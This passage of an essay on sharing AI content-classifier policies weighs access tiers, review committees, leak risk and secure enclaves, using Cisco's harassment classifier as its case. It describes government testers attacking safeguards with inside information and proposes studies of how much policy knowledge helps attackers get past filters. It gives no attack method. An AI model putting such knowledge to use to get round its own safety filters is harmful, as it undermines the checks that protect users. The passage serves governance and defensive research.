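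Larger companies have shared policy information with government testers. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation material to help them attack its safeguards, including the safeguards' design, their known weaknesses and detailed information about its content policy. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published a month earlier, lists the company's biological content policy among the unpublished material it gave the UK institute. Neither account makes clear whether the testers received the complete text that a classifier applies.

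Anthropic says the information helped the testers concentrate on promising targets, and that they found serious weaknesses, which it then fixed. This suggests that inside information helps an attacker, but it doesn't show how much the policy contributed, because the testers also had the design and the list of known weaknesses. Neither company reports a comparison with equally skilled testers who had none of this information.

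Government testers also have a different purpose from researchers. They look for ways past a filter and report them to the company. They may have no reason to ask whether the policy forbids too much, and no obligation to publish what they find. Sharing the policy with them does little to help an academic who wants to check a figure in Cisco's paper or a user who thinks a rule is unfair.

### Who decides, and who is left out

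The people who approve applications can also use that power to reject critics. If Cisco reviewed requests for its own documents, it could turn down a competitor, or a researcher who had criticised its products, and cite security as the reason. An outside committee would reduce that risk, especially if it included someone who studies moderation errors alongside the security specialists. Security specialists are likely to notice how an applicant might misuse a document, but less likely to notice who has been harmed by an unpublished rule.

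Even a fair committee will find some people easier to approve than others. It can quickly check a university address and a list of publications, but a freelance journalist or a volunteer at a small digital rights group has to explain more. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes matching the checks to the risk. The framework has four risk levels, and the checks range from none to documents about the specific project and oversight by the applicant's institution. By that standard, applicants should face much lighter checks for a harassment policy than for a policy on biological weapons.

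Most people affected by a policy will never apply for access. The Instagram user who posted about Öcalan, for example, wanted the post restored and had no research project. Approved researchers could partly protect such users' interests, but only if they are free to report what they find. IBBIS requires non-disclosure terms, which are reasonable for toxin sequences because outsiders don't need to debate individual sequences. But the public may have a strong interest in the exact wording of a boundary ruling, as it did with Meta's chatbot standards.

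An agreement for policy documents should therefore let researchers quote and criticise individual rulings. It could still forbid them to publish the adversarial conversations, and require them to give the developer a fixed period, such as 30 days, to fix a weakness before they disclose it. The developer could ask for a delay but not veto the criticism. If the agreement did not allow this criticism, controlled access might even reduce scrutiny, because the people best placed to find a bad rule would have promised not to discuss it.

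### Delay, leaks and upkeep

Reviewing applications takes time, and a classifier study may not stay reproducible for long. If a review takes six months and one of the commercial models Cisco used is withdrawn after five, the researcher will have the right policy document but be unable to reproduce the original number. Cisco could reduce the problem by storing each model's answers with the policy, so that researchers could at least check the calculations and look for labels that contradict the text.

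Delay also affects people who need the material for defence. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, discusses the conflict between restricting access to pathogen data and the need to share it quickly during an outbreak. Classifier operators would have a similar problem if a new way past their filters spread online and they had to apply for access to the best collection of examples. A scheme could approve other operators in advance so that they receive urgent material without a new review.

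A developer can't recall a document once someone leaks it. If each of *n* readers has an independent chance *p* of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

*P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each reader has a 1 percent chance of leaking the material, the chance of a leak is about 5 percent with five readers and about 40 percent with 50. The 1 percent is invented, and careful people may be much safer than that, but the total risk grows quickly with the number of readers. Cisco's employees and human annotators have already read its policy documents, so outside researchers would add to an existing risk. Journalists obtained Meta's list of dangerous organisations and its chatbot standards even though there was no scheme for sharing them.

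Researchers can also work with sensitive material without taking a copy away. SOMAR, a social media archive at the University of Michigan, keeps some datasets in a virtual enclave, a remote computer on which approved researchers do their analysis. A policy document could go into a similar enclave with an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-safeguard. Commercial models would be harder to include because they run on other companies' computers, so the text would have to leave the enclave. A reader could still remember a ruling or photograph the screen, but copying a whole document would take more effort and be easier to notice.

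SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders, goes further by letting people use a list they can't read. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, it encrypts both the customer's order and the list of dangerous sequences, and compares them in encrypted form. Nobody can use the list as a guide to dangerous sequences. The technique would not transfer directly to a policy document, because a language model has to read the rules in plain text. But Cisco could run the model itself and let researchers submit conversations for labelling, so that they could check the labels but not the rulings behind them. Cisco would have to limit the number or choice of conversations to stop people working out the rules by trial and error.

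Someone also has to maintain the scheme for years. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* expresses doubt that university laboratories will do so. Promotion committees, in its author's experience, have only recently begun to value open-source software, and most would not give similar credit for a restricted release that is expensive to run. Cisco could afford the scheme more easily, but might abandon it when it dropped a product or reorganised a department. An endowment and a named successor, as at IBBIS, protect against that, but may be excessive for a harassment policy, which will probably lose most of its sensitivity as Cisco revises it.

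### Tiers for a classifier policy

Cisco could divide its material by sensitivity, as the Paraphrase team did, instead of treating each policy document as a single item. In *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis*, Marcotte, Rush and Ogden-Schuette (2023) argue that a choice between public and restricted data is no longer adequate, and describe seven tiers with increasing requirements. Four tiers would probably be enough for the harassment study.

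| Access | Material | What readers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The format description, the list of sampled WildChat conversations, and each model's labels for them | Recalculate the disagreement rates and work out positive agreement |
| Identified readers, including journalists | Versions 1.0 and 1.5 of the policy without the adversarial examples, and the text of each patch | Judge the rulings and check whether the remaining disagreements are really ambiguous |
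| Approved researchers | The complete documents, the exact prompts and the human annotators' labels | Run the models again and try to obtain the published numbers |
| Approved researchers inside an enclave | Customer conversations used for refinement, and the software that selected the WildChat sample | Repeat the sampling and the revision of the policy |

Sharing the material in the first row carries little risk, because the conversations are already public and Cisco did not write them to defeat its classifier. The labels alone would settle most of the doubts about what the 57-fold figure measures.

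The material in the second row would help people who want to challenge the rules. It would also show what the patches behind the higher F1 score changed. If Cisco considered some rulings too useful to an attacker, it could move them to the third row and mark where it had removed them.

The access described in the third row would make a result reproduction possible for the first time. A team could give both versions of the policy to the same models, if they were still available, and compare the labels with Cisco's. By repeating the runs several times, the team could check whether the published figures fall within the normal range of variation. One or two competent teams would be enough to check the numbers for everyone else, so Cisco could approve only a few researchers and keep the risk of a leak low.

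Access to the material in the fourth row would be the hardest to arrange. Customers may not have agreed to let outsiders read their conversations, and the selection software is part of a commercial product. Researchers could check most of the paper's claims without that material. If they had the list of sampled conversations, they would only have to trust Cisco's account of how it chose them.

The tiers would suit some policies better than others. For a policy on counterfeit tickets, the second row could be public, and the third might need only a name and a signed agreement. For Anthropic's policy on biological weapons, even the rulings might belong in an enclave, with reviewers who know the subject well enough to recognise a dangerous detail.

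Approved researchers could also run the missing comparison between testers who have read a policy and testers who haven't. Government testers are obvious candidates because they already work with unpublished policy information. The researchers could give different testers the exclusions, the boundary rulings or the adversarial examples to find out which part helps most. A developer could then publish any part that gave testers no meaningful advantage, and test the rest again when the classifier changed.
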